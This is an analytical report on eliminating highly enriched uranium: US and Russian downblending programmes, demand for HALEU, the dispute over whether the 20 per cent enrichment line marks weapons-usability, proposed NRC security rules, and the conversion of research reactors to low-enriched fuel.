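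Most of the effort of making HEU goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, when the plant has to process a large mass of uranium-238. Diluting HEU to 4.95 per cent therefore destroys only 43 of the 193 SWU that went into it. The other 150 remain in the LEU, which is why buyers will pay for it. Diluting to 19.75 per cent destroys only 16 SWU, about 8 per cent of the original effort.

The difference between 16 and 193 SWU hardly matters to a sub-state group, which has no cascade and can supply neither. A state with centrifuges faces a delay of months, perhaps less if it has a large plant. That delay still has some value if inspectors are present and can raise the alarm. The setback is much greater if the LEU leaves the country and a reactor burns it, because the state then has to start again from natural uranium.

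### The American purchase of Russian HEU

The largest downblending programme began in 1993, when the United States agreed to buy, over 20 years, the uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian HEU taken from dismantled weapons. Russia diluted the HEU in its own plants and shipped only LEU, and American power companies bought the fuel. People in the trade called it Megatons to Megawatts, and for much of that time it fuelled about a tenth of US electricity generation. The last shipment arrived in December 2013.

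Russia delivered roughly 14,400 tonnes of LEU and received about $17 billion, or $34 million for each tonne of HEU. Each tonne of HEU yielded about 28.9 tonnes of LEU, which implies an average enrichment of 4.6 per cent if the HEU was enriched to 90 per cent and the diluent to 1.5 per cent. Officials often said that the purchase had eliminated 20,000 warheads. That figure is based on an assumed 25 kg of HEU per warhead, not on a count of weapons that anyone saw dismantled.

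The purchase did little to limit the Russian state, which kept several hundred tonnes of HEU and had a huge enrichment industry that could have made more. The case for it as protection against theft is stronger. In the 1990s Russian nuclear sites were short of money and their guards were sometimes unpaid, and the programme gave the owner an income from material that had mainly been an expense. But, as Bunn's point about large stocks implies, the danger did not fall in proportion to the tonnage. It fell most at sites that gave up all their HEU. Transporting HEU from storage to the blending plants also added some risk.

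The programme probably lasted mainly because the fuel had a market, so neither government had to find $17 billion in its budget. Plutonium, which had no ready market, has been much harder to dispose of.

### American surplus HEU

The United States has also diluted much of its own surplus, though less than its declarations might suggest. *No More Excuses for Failing to Downblend*, an undated article by the American watchdog group POGO, puts the total declared surplus at 375 tonnes, including the 200 tonnes declared in 2005. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Declassifies Declassification of Downblending Move* reports that DOE had downblended 160 tonnes by the end of September 2018 and expected to reach 162 tonnes a year later. Most of the gap between 375 and 162 comes from the 160 tonnes for the navy. POGO blamed DOE for dismantling weapons and diluting uranium too slowly. That criticism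 may well be fair, but a faster schedule would not have affected the naval share.

DOE later added 25 tonnes from what it called the national security inventory, to be diluted for making tritium. It has continued downblending since, but now plans to dilute only small amounts. In its budget request to Congress, the *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, DOE promises to eliminate "hundreds of kg" of surplus HEU in the year, whereas the Russian programme averaged 25 tonnes a year. The request includes $118 million for the budget line that funds this work, but that line also covers the conversion of research reactors, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per tonne.

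The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU remained worldwide at the start of 2025, including about 1,100 tonnes in weapons or available for them. The two programmes had diluted about 660 tonnes, a little over half as much as remained. The Panel calls the effort to eliminate weapons material "stalled". Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's country profile *United States of America* puts the American stock at 483 tonnes, with 361 tonnes available for weapons.

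Some of the most useful dilution may now involve very little material, because clearing out a poorly guarded civilian site could do more to prevent theft than removing several tonnes from a well-guarded American vault. The Panel estimates that all the countries without nuclear weapons together hold only about 4 tonnes of HEU. DOE plans to send a mobile melting unit to Norway so that Norway can dilute its last HEU into a form suitable for disposal.

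### Competing claims on what is left

American officials increasingly treat HEU as a store of enrichment work that they cannot easily replace. Suppliers of foreign uranium and enrichment technology usually require that the product be used only for peaceful purposes. The United States needs uranium free of such promises, which officials call unobligated, for military uses. Its last plant able to produce unobligated enriched uranium closed in 2013, so any unobligated HEU that goes to one customer leaves less for the others.

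The navy has the largest claim, since American submarines and aircraft carriers run on HEU. GAO reports that the existing allocation should last until the 2050s. A switch to LEU would remove the need for most of this reserve. The Nonproliferation Fuels Development budget line, which funded research on LEU naval fuel, received $20 million in 2024. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) shows no funding for it in 2025, requests none for 2026, and proposes that Congress cancel $9.4 million in unspent funds.

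The second military use is making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear warheads. Tritium decays by half in about 12 years, so the government has to keep making more. It does so in two power reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, and these reactors must run on unobligated LEU. For years the LEU has come from diluted HEU. GAO expects this downblending to finish by 2027, after which the stored LEU should last until the early 2040s. Downblending makes the uranium useless to thieves and also helps supply the nuclear arsenal. The two aims do not conflict, but the dilution went ahead because the government needed fuel for making tritium.

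Civilian demand for HALEU has grown fastest. Many developers of new reactors want it, but there is still no commercial American supply. In May 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to release at least 20 tonnes into a fuel bank for private projects on DOE land, including reactors to power AI data centres. By the time of GAO's audit, fifteen companies had asked DOE for HALEU, and DOE had made conditional commitments to eight.

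Much of the HALEU is to come from H-Canyon, a 1950s chemical separation plant at Savannah River. The 2025 plan covered only the 3.1 tonnes that the site could make from HEU already stored there as a liquid. By March 2026 the goal had risen to 22.8 tonnes, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Savannah River to supply 22.8 tons of uranium for DOE* (2026). A manager at the site told local residents that the first production cycle would start in October 2027 and the first shipment would leave by January 2028. She estimated demand at 49 tonnes.

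The larger goal partly reverses an earlier decision. In 2022 DOE chose to process used reactor fuel from a storage pool at Savannah River without recovering its uranium. The HEU would have gone into the site's radioactive waste, which another plant turns into glass. Now the site intends to recover uranium and dilute it to HALEU. Both methods get rid of HEU, but uranium locked in highly radioactive glass is of little use to anyone, whereas HALEU will travel by road to fuel factories and reactors. The new plan makes sense as energy policy, but it does less than the old one to make the material unattractive to thieves.

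The delivery dates look optimistic. DOE told GAO that it would have about 21.2 tonnes of HALEU for reactor developers by the end of 2028. In its latest budget request, DOE said that its programmes for surplus material had supplied just over 1 tonne and would reach about 7 tonnes by the end of September 2027. Unless other sources make up the difference, these programmes would have to supply around 14 tonnes more in the following 15 months, just as H-Canyon starts up after a long pause. DOE cautions that the quantities may change.

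These totals also do not measure how much HEU has been eliminated. They include HALEU recovered from scrap, and the Department of Energy's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* reports another 1.7 tonnes returned from a Japanese research facility. Some of the supply is newly enriched. Power Magazine's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* says that Centrus, an American enrichment company, had produced more than 1,900 kg of HALEU, measured as uranium hexafluoride, by June 2026. The department has an option to buy more for $17 million a tonne. At that price, the 4.7 tonnes of HALEU from one tonne of 90 per cent HEU would be worth about $80 million. A price like this gives the owner a reason to dilute HEU, but also to stop at 19.75 per cent.

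### New HEU production

The military stocks will run out eventually, and the United States plans to produce HEU again. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that looks after weapons and naval fuel, expects to need about 1.7 million SWU a year by the 2050s, with 1.2 million for naval fuel and 0.5 million for tritium. American policy still rules out new enrichment for the weapons themselves, according to GAO.

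The HEU plant is planned for Erwin, Tennessee. In September 2025 NNSA gave BWXT, which already makes naval fuel, a $1.5 billion contract to license, build and run it. Power Magazine reports that BWXT will apply for a licence in early 2027 and that the plant will produce HEU when it opens around 2035. GAO, working from NNSA's planning documents, reports that the plant may first make small amounts of LEU for tritium production and will switch to HEU only around 2049. GAO's date is more plausible because the navy's stock is supposed to last into the 2050s.

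The design needs little capacity at Erwin because most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 20 per cent. A plant of about 1.5 million SWU a year would make LEU and then enrich it to HALEU, and Erwin would enrich the HALEU to HEU with only 50,000 SWU a year. At 16 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for about 3 tonnes of 90 per cent HEU annually, several times the "hundreds of kg" that DOE plans to dilute in 2027. The new HEU would be at a guarded site with a long history of handling such material, so it would not be easy to steal. But the total stock could begin to grow again, and the United States would not be the only country producing HEU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials lists India as producing it for naval reactors and Pakistan as producing it for weapons.

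NNSA estimates that its whole enrichment programme will cost $36.8 billion up to 2052, and $140 billion by 2105 with inflation. GAO regards the estimate to 2105 as preliminary and did not test its reliability. It criticises NNSA for leaving the costs out of a plan that is legally required to include them, which makes it hard for Congress to compare the programme with anything else. Another obstacle was the lack of centrifuges free of foreign parts, as GAO found none in operation in February 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Centrus ships first new centrifuge from Oak Ridge to Ohio* (2026) reports that Centrus now says it has an entirely domestic supply chain for its new machines.

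One alternative is to dilute more of the weapons stock. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *International Panel on Fissile Materials* (2018) summarises the physicist Frank von Hippel's argument that a plant to produce LEU by 2038 would be at least two decades premature if the government declared more weapons uranium surplus. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued that the extra 25 tonnes for tritium made a new plant less urgent, but that one would still be needed eventually.

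Diluting one tonne of 90 per cent HEU to 4.95 per cent replaces about 150,000 SWU of enrichment. At NNSA's projected rate of 500,000 SWU a year for tritium production, von Hippel's proposal would use about 3.3 tonnes of HEU annually, or 67 tonnes over two decades. That is a little under a fifth of the 361 tonnes that the Ban Monitor lists as available for weapons. It would leave that much less HEU to steal and put off the need for a very expensive plant for tritium, but the navy's need would remain. How much HEU the arsenal could spare depends on how many warheads the United States intends to keep and how much uranium each contains. Von Hippel himself wanted people with access to the classified figures to check his conclusion.

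## Deciding how far to dilute: the dispute over the 20 per cent line

An owner who dilutes HEU into fuel for a research reactor or one of the new power reactors usually stops at 19.75 per cent, just below the official limit of 20 per cent. Stopping there protects against theft only if uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent is of little use to a thief, as most officials have assumed for decades. In 2024 five American specialists argued that this assumption was wrong, while governments were preparing to put tonnes of the material into commercial use.

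### Where the line came from

The 20 per cent line dates from 1954. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, the United States began exporting research reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran American nuclear programmes, had to decide what fuel to send with them. Higher enrichment allows a smaller core that supplies more neutrons for experiments, so the AEC wanted the highest enrichment that would not spread nuclear weapons.

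Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the AEC, gave advice based on information from Los Alamos. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, a 2025 post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, quotes it. Uranium at 10 per cent was "not suitable for any practical weapon", and uranium above 20 per cent should not be exported at all. Between the two, Hafstad would let a country hold a limited amount:

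total uranium in kg = 2 / C^1.7

C is the enrichment as a fraction. The formula allows 100 kg at 10 per cent, 50 kg at 15 per cent and 31 kg at 20 per cent. Hafstad thought a country could not make a weapon from 20 per cent uranium if it never had enough of it. He did not claim that the material was useless for weapons.

Early exports respected the limit on quantity, but it later disappeared. The IAEA came to class all uranium below 20 per cent as "indirect use material", which needs further enrichment before it can go into a weapon. American domestic security rules also exempted any quantity below 20 per cent. Writing in *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) trace these rules to an AEC study of the mid-1960s. The NRC adopted 20 per cent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in 1979. Before then, the two superpowers had ignored even the limit on enrichment and supplied weapon-grade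 fuel to about forty countries, until India's first nuclear test in 1974 brought the limit back for new exports.

Nobody outside government knows exactly why regulators dropped the quantity limit, because the details are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw no need for it because uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent was rare, a single research reactor held too little for a weapon, and simultaneous thefts from several reactors seemed implausible. The industry panel that shaped the AEC's outlook also expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, and this uranium would have seemed a minor worry by comparison. The explanation is plausible, but Kemp and colleagues inferred it, and they want the line moved.

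### Why critical mass has no step at 20 per cent

A chain reaction keeps going only if, on average, at least one neutron from each split atom splits another. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal. Uranium-238 absorbs others, or takes so much of their energy that they contribute less to the reaction. Dilution makes both losses worse, because a neutron has to travel further before it meets an atom of uranium-235. A bigger sphere compensates, since its volume grows faster than its surface and a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Each reduction in enrichment therefore requires a somewhat larger sphere. The only physical threshold comes at around 6 per cent, where the losses to uranium-238 are so great that no sphere is large enough.

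In Bathke's figures, bare critical mass rises roughly fifteenfold as enrichment falls from 93 to 20 per cent, so on average it grows with the 1.76th power of the dilution. Hafstad's exponent of 1.7 is so close that his sliding scale was probably just following critical mass. At the same rate, critical mass is about 2 per cent larger at 19.75 per cent enrichment than at 20 per cent. The true difference may be nearer 3 per cent, because the curve gets steeper as enrichment falls, but either increase is trivial to someone who already needs a truck to move the uranium.

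Setting any limit above 6 per cent therefore means judging how large and awkward a load has to be before it counts as safe. A regulator still needs a number, and 20 per cent has the advantage that almost every country already uses it. But the 1954 judgement was about countries holding a few dozen kilograms.

### The case for a lower limit

Kemp and colleagues, who count uranium as HALEU from 10 per cent upwards, base their argument mainly on quantity. Many new reactor designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU, and most designers prefer 19.75 per cent because more uranium-235 makes nearly every design problem easier. The US government was funding more than ten such designs, including TerraPower's Natrium. In 2018 the industry's lobbying organisation asked for more than a hundred tons of HALEU a year by the end of the decade. That has not happened, but IANS's *China holds edge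 in advanced nuclear fuel*, a news report on GAO's 2026 audit, reports that in 2024 DOE expected demand to reach 50 tonnes a year by 2035 and about 500 by 2050.

They claim that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. They estimate that between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne of 19.75 per cent HALEU could produce an explosion as large as Hiroshima's or larger. If so, one reactor's fuel could be enough for a bomb. They admit that designing such a weapon would be challenging, but see no convincing reason why it could not be done. In the article they discuss what follows "if the weapons usability of HALEU is borne out", whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), a press release from Lyman's employer, reports the usability as a finding.

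The article is as much about states as about terrorists. A country without enrichment plants cannot make a uranium bomb directly from ordinary power-reactor fuel, because someone would first have to enrich the fuel further. If HALEU can be used in a bomb without further enrichment, that obstacle disappears for such a country, as it does for a thief. Kemp and colleagues write that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". This is the article's weakest claim, because they do not explain how they arrived at that estimate, and it makes sense only for a country that has already designed, built and hidden everything except the uranium.

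They recommend that Congress have the NNSA commission a new study by weapons-laboratory experts, and that an independent body with security clearances then check the work, because DOE is paying for HALEU and has an interest in the answer. They expect the study to produce a lower limit and think that keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 per cent would be a reasonable balance. If reactors go on using higher enrichments, they recommend that owners guard significant quantities as Category I, like HEU and plutonium. Category I security is meant to prevent theft, while Category II, the highest HALEU can now reach, is meant to detect it early.

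### The replies

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, attack both the estimate and the policy. The estimate uses a simple formula from the wartime bomb project. They argue that the formula was meant for much more highly enriched material and is unreliable for HALEU because some of its simplifying assumptions no longer hold. Applied outside these limits, it would also predict a large explosion from uranium enriched to 6 per cent, which Kemp and colleagues themselves regard as impractical. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12 per cent, but it does not show that the correct figure is 20. Cosgrove and Read also say that nobody can properly measure the difficulty without classified information.

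The two sides also disagree about the 1984 congressional testimony of J. Carson Mark, who had led the weapons design division at Los Alamos. Kemp and colleagues cite him as confirming that uranium is weapons-usable down to 10 per cent enrichment. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, in which Mark said that such a weapon was "possible on paper to imagine" but that the penalties were "quite tremendous", and warned against sorting materials into black and white. The fuller quotation supports Kemp's claim less than the citation suggests. It offers little support for the 20 per cent line either, since a rule that treats 19.75 and 20.25 per cent as different kinds of material makes the sort of division Mark warned against.

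Their objection to the cost of a lower limit is stronger. Kemp and colleagues say in one sentence that a limit of 10 to 12 per cent would let many designs go ahead with "only modest economic consequences". Cosgrove and Read traced the supporting reference to the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which produce roughly 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity, and found little in it about enrichment. The effects would differ greatly between designs:

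- The smallest reactors lose many neutrons through the surface of the core and need higher enrichment to make up for it.
- Reactors that use TRISO fuel, tiny uranium spheres in protective coatings, could probably run below 10 per cent if they were large, but small ones would not be viable.
- Fast reactors such as Natrium need more than 12 per cent if they run on uranium. Under the proposed limit they would have to use plutonium or not be built.

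The possible switch to plutonium matters most for theft. A limit meant to remove a material that may not work in a weapon could push some developers towards plutonium, which certainly does, and a few kilograms of separated plutonium are far easier to steal than a tonne of uranium. Kemp and colleagues do not discuss this. The objection applies only to the limit. Cosgrove and Read do not discuss the alternative of keeping the enrichment and guarding the fuel as Category I, which would cost more but leave every design possible.

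They also point out that governments tolerate the plutonium in used reactor fuel, although a test has shown that such plutonium can explode. They are right that societies accept some risk of proliferation in return for nuclear power. But once the plutonium is separated, its owner must guard 2 kg or more of it as Category I, so the comparison better supports guarding HALEU more heavily than leaving the rules alone.

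The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in an open letter to *Science* that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion, and credited inspections, accounting and physical protection. This record is strong evidence about research reactors but much weaker evidence about power reactors, because research reactors use only small amounts, which is the reason Kemp and colleagues give for the old rule having been tolerable.

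The society also wrongly accused the article of calling any material with a finite critical mass weapons-usable. The article dismisses uranium enriched to just above 6 per cent because it would need a prohibitively large mass. The society's letter makes a stronger objection, shared by Cosgrove and Read, to asking for a study and announcing the result in advance. The letter also says that turning some advanced reactor fuels into a weapon would be highly complex and in certain cases impossible, so a regulator cannot judge from enrichment alone how useful a stolen fuel element would be.

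The society's main political objection is that the United States should not redraw the line alone. The IAEA and its members settled the definitions together, and a separate American limit could make it harder to work with allies on non-proliferation. Kemp and colleagues would answer that American decisions on HALEU set the pattern for other countries, which will copy a fuel that the United States has made normal. Both arguments could be right. A country can guard its own HALEU more heavily on its own, but a limit on what reactors may burn would achieve little if Russia and China, the only countries that can now make HALEU at scale, ignored it.

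Weapons laboratories could settle some of this, at least in private. They could say below what enrichment a weapon becomes impractical, how much the form of the fuel matters, and whether a group without a state's resources would have any real chance of building one. Reactor engineers could say which designs fail at 12 per cent. But calculation can't determine how small a group's chance has to be before lighter security is acceptable, or whether fast reactors are worth the extra risk. People who accepted the same technical answers could still choose different limits, which may be partly why all sides were so ready to ask for a study.

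### Lyman's Category I quantity

Lyman has since developed the guarding option in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), which proposes that HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 should get protection similar to that for Category I amounts of HEU and plutonium. He notes that public reports from the US national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. His analysis uses only public information and computer codes.

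Lyman's threshold of 20 kg is reasonable if one accepts the premise. A bare critical mass of 93 per cent HEU contains about 48 kg of uranium-235, and one of 20 per cent uranium contains about 154 kg, or 3.2 times as much. Category I for HEU starts at 5 kg. Multiplying that by 3.2 gives 16 kg, so Lyman's threshold is slightly more lenient than simple scaling would make it. But scaling assumes that difficulty grows only with critical mass, which his critics dispute.

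The table applies his threshold and Hafstad's old limit to different enrichments. The last column shows how much fuel an owner would get by diluting HEU to each level, calculated from the mass balance for downblending.

| Enrichment | Hafstad's limit for one country (kg of uranium) | Uranium that contains 20 kg of uranium-235 (kg) | Product per tonne of 90% HEU mixed with natural uranium (tonnes) |
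|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 9.6 |
| 12% | 74 | 167 | 7.9 |
| 15% | 50 | 133 | 6.2 |
| 19.75% | 32 | 101 | 4.7 |

For uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, Lyman's threshold is about 100 kg. New reactors would hold from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes, so nearly all of them, and the factories that make their fuel, would become Category I sites. A large plant might be able to afford the guards, but a microreactor with little electricity to sell might not. The proposal could therefore push designers of small reactors towards lower enrichment almost as strongly as a legal limit would, while still leaving them the choice.

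The weight of the material is a reason to require less than full Category I protection. A thief might carry off enough HEU for a bomb in one trip, but he would need a vehicle and a lot of time to take several hundred kilograms of HALEU. Guards who learn of the theft at once and can slow it down have a fair chance of stopping it. But stopping an insider who takes small amounts over months depends more on accurate accounting than on the size of the guard force.

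### What the US government has done

Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, replied to the article in January 2025. Her letter, published by NNSA (2025), said that the agency was "finalizing plans" for a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She took no position on 12 per cent. She wrote that reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form all mattered, and that the NNSA and its laboratories had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU, though most of the resulting reports were classified. She also wanted American reactors to compete well abroad.

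Hruby left with the change of administration that month. IPFM, which von Hippel co-founded, reported at the time that the study was still expected to go ahead but questioned whether her successor would be as interested. By early October 2026 there was no public sign that the study had started or been formally cancelled. The one step that Kemp and colleagues, the American Nuclear Society and the NNSA had all supported seems to have stalled.

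The NRC has gone further, in a rule with a very different purpose. Its requirements for Category II material date from 1979. After the September 2001 attacks, it ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and III material. It never wrote equivalent measures for Category II because no fuel plant then held a Category II quantity. In March 2019 it released a draft basis for better rules for comment, and by October NRC staff had released a paper on discontinuing the work.

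In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC responded with *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published on 26 June that it expects to save industry between $557 million and $1 billion over 30 years. Most of the rule would relax requirements, but it would tighten them for Category II material at fixed sites. Owners would have to detect theft promptly (the general standard now is early detection), delay the bulk theft of material, and analyse their site's weak points. The NRC says this would match protection to "the attractiveness of the material".

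This follows the reasoning about bulky material fairly closely, but it is much less than Lyman wants. HALEU would stay in Category II in any quantity, and existing owners could keep their approved security plans because the NRC considers that these already meet the new objectives. The NRC also wants more power reactors to have an exemption that puts fuel inside the guarded perimeter under the reactor's own security rules. It calls those rules more stringent, but they exist to prevent sabotage, and the same proposal would loosen them by dropping the minimum of ten armed responders and letting some operators rely on the police. HALEU might therefore be better protected at the fuel factory than at the reactor.

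The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemns the rule as a whole but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot". Comments on the rule closed on 27 July. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the president's order gives the NRC 18 months to finalise its new rules. That puts the deadline in late November 2026. As of early October, the agency appears not to have issued the final security rule. Meanwhile, reactor developers are designing their cores around 19.75 per cent, and each finished design makes a lower limit more expensive to impose.

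## Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel

Many research reactors have switched from uranium enriched to around 90 per cent to 19.75 per cent fuel, under a programme that the United States began in 1978. This is the same level that developers of new power reactors want to move up to. The dispute over the 20 per cent line matters less here, since everyone in it agrees that 93 per cent uranium is far more useful to a thief than 19.75 per cent uranium. Unlike diluting a stockpile, conversion also ends a reactor's need for regular deliveries of fresh HEU.

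### Why research reactors used HEU

A research reactor supplies neutrons, not electricity. Physicists use the neutrons to study materials, and companies use them to make medical isotopes or change the electrical properties of silicon. Users want a high flux, or many neutrons crossing each square centimetre every second. At the same power, a compact core gives a higher flux than a large one, and HEU allows a compact core because nearly every uranium atom in it can split. Most research reactors built up to the late 1970s therefore ran on HEU, some of it enriched to 93 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026).

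Many of these reactors stood on university campuses. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (2016) describes research reactors, particularly those at universities, as lightly guarded compared with weapons facilities. Campuses are open to students and visitors, and few universities could pay for armed guards. If thieves prefer the weakest site, as Bunn argues, a campus with HEU is an obvious target. Used fuel from a powerful reactor remains too radioactive to handle safely for years, so the main worry is fresh fuel in storage and the fuel of very low-power reactors, which never becomes very radioactive.

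The programme was first called Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors, and the NNSA now runs its successor. Russia did similar work on the reactors it had exported, and by 2016 it had converted all those outside the former Soviet Union, but not the ones in Russia.

### Packing in more uranium

An operator can rarely enlarge the core, so the new fuel has to fit where the old fuel was. A typical fuel plate has a thin layer of uranium compound mixed with aluminium powder, sealed between two aluminium sheets. Engineers describe the layer by its uranium density, in grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the same volume, the density has to rise as the enrichment falls:

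LEU density = HEU density × (HEU enrichment / LEU enrichment)

Fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent needs 4.7 times the uranium density of fuel enriched to 93 per cent to hold the same amount of uranium-235. If a layer of HEU fuel holds 1.3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, 1.21 grams are uranium-235 and 0.09 grams are uranium-238. The LEU layer needs 6.1 grams of uranium to hold the same 1.21 grams of uranium-235. The other 4.9 grams are uranium-238, more than fifty times as much as in the HEU layer. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so the designer usually has to add extra uranium-235. Adding 10 per cent more would bring the density to 6.7 grams per cubic centimetre.

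The table gives approximate textbook densities for the main LEU fuels, except for the 5.3 grams, which is for the new fuel of Belgium's BR2 reactor. The last column shows the density of 93 per cent enriched fuel that each could replace without changing the amount of uranium-235.

| LEU fuel | Uranium density (g/cm³) | Density of 93% fuel it can replace (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide | 2.3 | 0.5 |
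| Uranium oxide | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Uranium silicide, standard | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Uranium silicide, high-density | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles in aluminium | 8 | 1.7 |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum alloy | 15 | 3.2 |

A reactor with thinly loaded HEU plates can switch to an existing LEU fuel. But FRM II, a 20-megawatt reactor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), has plates that hold up to about 3 grams of HEU per cubic centimetre, so it needs about 14 grams of LEU per cubic centimetre. Only the solid alloy, called monolithic fuel, reaches that density. TUM also holds that no other LEU fuel would let the reactor perform as intended, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel innovation means research reactor can transition from HEU*. Making the fuel layer thicker lowers the required density somewhat, but thicker plates leave less space for cooling water.

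Even when enough uranium-235 fits in the low-enriched fuel, the reactor usually loses some performance, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons that would otherwise reach the experiments. If the flux falls by 10 per cent, a measurement that needs a fixed number of neutrons takes about 11 per cent longer. Operators can compensate by running at higher power, but the cooling system then has to remove more heat. The plans for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reactor raise its power from 6 to 7 megawatts, and those for the University of Missouri reactor from 10 to 12.

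Conversion improves security less than the fall in enrichment suggests, because the core still holds about the same amount of uranium-235. A bare critical mass at 20 per cent enrichment contains about three times as much uranium-235 as one at 93 per cent, so a thief would need about three times as many core loads, each weighing nearly five times as much. That is a large obstacle at a reactor that keeps only a few kilograms of fresh fuel.

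### The steps of a conversion

A conversion starts with a feasibility study, in which engineers model the core with LEU and check whether the reactor can still do its work, be cooled and be shut down safely. By 2009 the staff of BR2 had concluded that their reactor could convert, provided someone could make and qualify the fuel. BR2 is a difficult case because its operators rearrange the core between cycles to suit different users. The reactor runs seven 30-day cycles a year, and more than a dozen specialists from Argonne National Laboratory have supported the conversion over a decade (gHale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*).

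The operator next chooses a fuel. BR2's engineers first planned to use uranium-molybdenum particles but later chose the high-density silicide. Using a fuel that regulators have already accepted saves years of testing. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists two such fuels from earlier work, the standard silicide and a uranium-zirconium hydride for TRIGA reactors, a common type of training reactor.

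A new fuel has to be qualified, which means proving that it stays intact in the reactor. Splitting atoms produces heat and gas, which can make a fuel plate swell, blister or leak. Engineers irradiate small samples first, then full-size plates and finally complete fuel elements. For BR2, the plan was to run three test elements for three or four cycles, until they had used up as much as 60 per cent of their uranium-235. Between cycles, staff would inspect the elements and check the surrounding water for leaked radioactive material. After a cooling period, specialists would take two of the elements apart for examination.

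These tests can fail, and a failure may delay conversion by years. TUM (2025) reported that new test plates for FRM II had withstood two cycles in BR2, after different materials had failed similar tests. The result was encouraging, but the developers still have to test a larger assembly.

The operator then submits the test results and a new safety analysis to the national regulator. Approval can be slow even for a small reactor. In Japan, Kindai University's conversion was still going through regulatory procedures in 2026, judging by a talk listed in the European Nuclear Society's *Preliminary Programme RRFM 2026* (2026).

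Once the regulator agrees, the staff load the LEU, all at once or a few elements at a time over several cycles. They bring the reactor up to power gradually and compare its behaviour with the calculations. The last step is to remove the old fuel. Used fuel usually cools in a pool before a crew ships it in a shielded cask, often to the country that supplied it. Until then the site still has HEU, even if the reactor runs on LEU or has closed for good.

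### Counting conversions and shutdowns

According to the Department of Energy, the programme had converted or verified the shutdown of 111 reactors and isotope production facilities by the end of September 2025. This is the latest official figure, and the department does not give separate numbers for conversions and shutdowns.

The last published breakdown of conversions and shutdowns dates from April 2016, when Physics Today reported 68 converted reactors, one converted isotope facility and 26 verified shutdowns, 95 in all. The total has since risen by 16 to 111. NNSA's undated page on new fuels gives an earlier count of 109 (104 reactors and five isotope facilities). The two later additions were reactors, bringing the number of reactors to 106. FRM II's *fact check* puts the number of reactors converted worldwide at over 70 as of 2024. If that figure uses the same definitions, roughly a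 third of the 106 reactors on NNSA's list closed instead of converting.

A shutdown may protect the public at least as well as a conversion if the fuel is also removed. But many old reactors would have closed anyway, so the total of 111 overstates what the programme achieved by replacing fuel. The total also leaves out some shutdowns, because the programme did not count them in its early years, as the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) points out.

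Progress has also slowed. In 2016 the NNSA hoped to deal with another 61 facilities by 2035. At the pace since then, about 1.7 a year, it would not finish until the early 2050s. Many of the 61 were presumably in Russia, which had 41 reactors running on HEU and did not consider converting them a priority. The American and Russian governments had already stopped cooperating by 2016, so better American fuel would not have been enough to meet the target.

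### Kyoto, Kazakhstan and Venezuela

The two latest additions to the count are both from the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, a very low-power facility with three separate cores in one building, where researchers rearrange the fuel to test reactor designs. Japan and the United States began work on the conversion in the late 2000s and formally committed to it at a summit in 2016. The operators stopped the facility in 2021, when the irradiated HEU left. NNSA (2024) announced in November that Core C had switched to silicide fuel and counted it as number 110.

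Cores A and B use solid materials instead of water to slow their neutrons, and no existing LEU fuel suited them. South Korea's atomic energy institute turned a uranium-molybdenum alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed it into hundreds of small pieces with aluminium cladding. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) announced the conversion in December. The facility still needed the Japanese regulator's approval to restart. NNSA did not give the weight of the HEU in either announcement, so the two entries in the count show little about how much material left the site.

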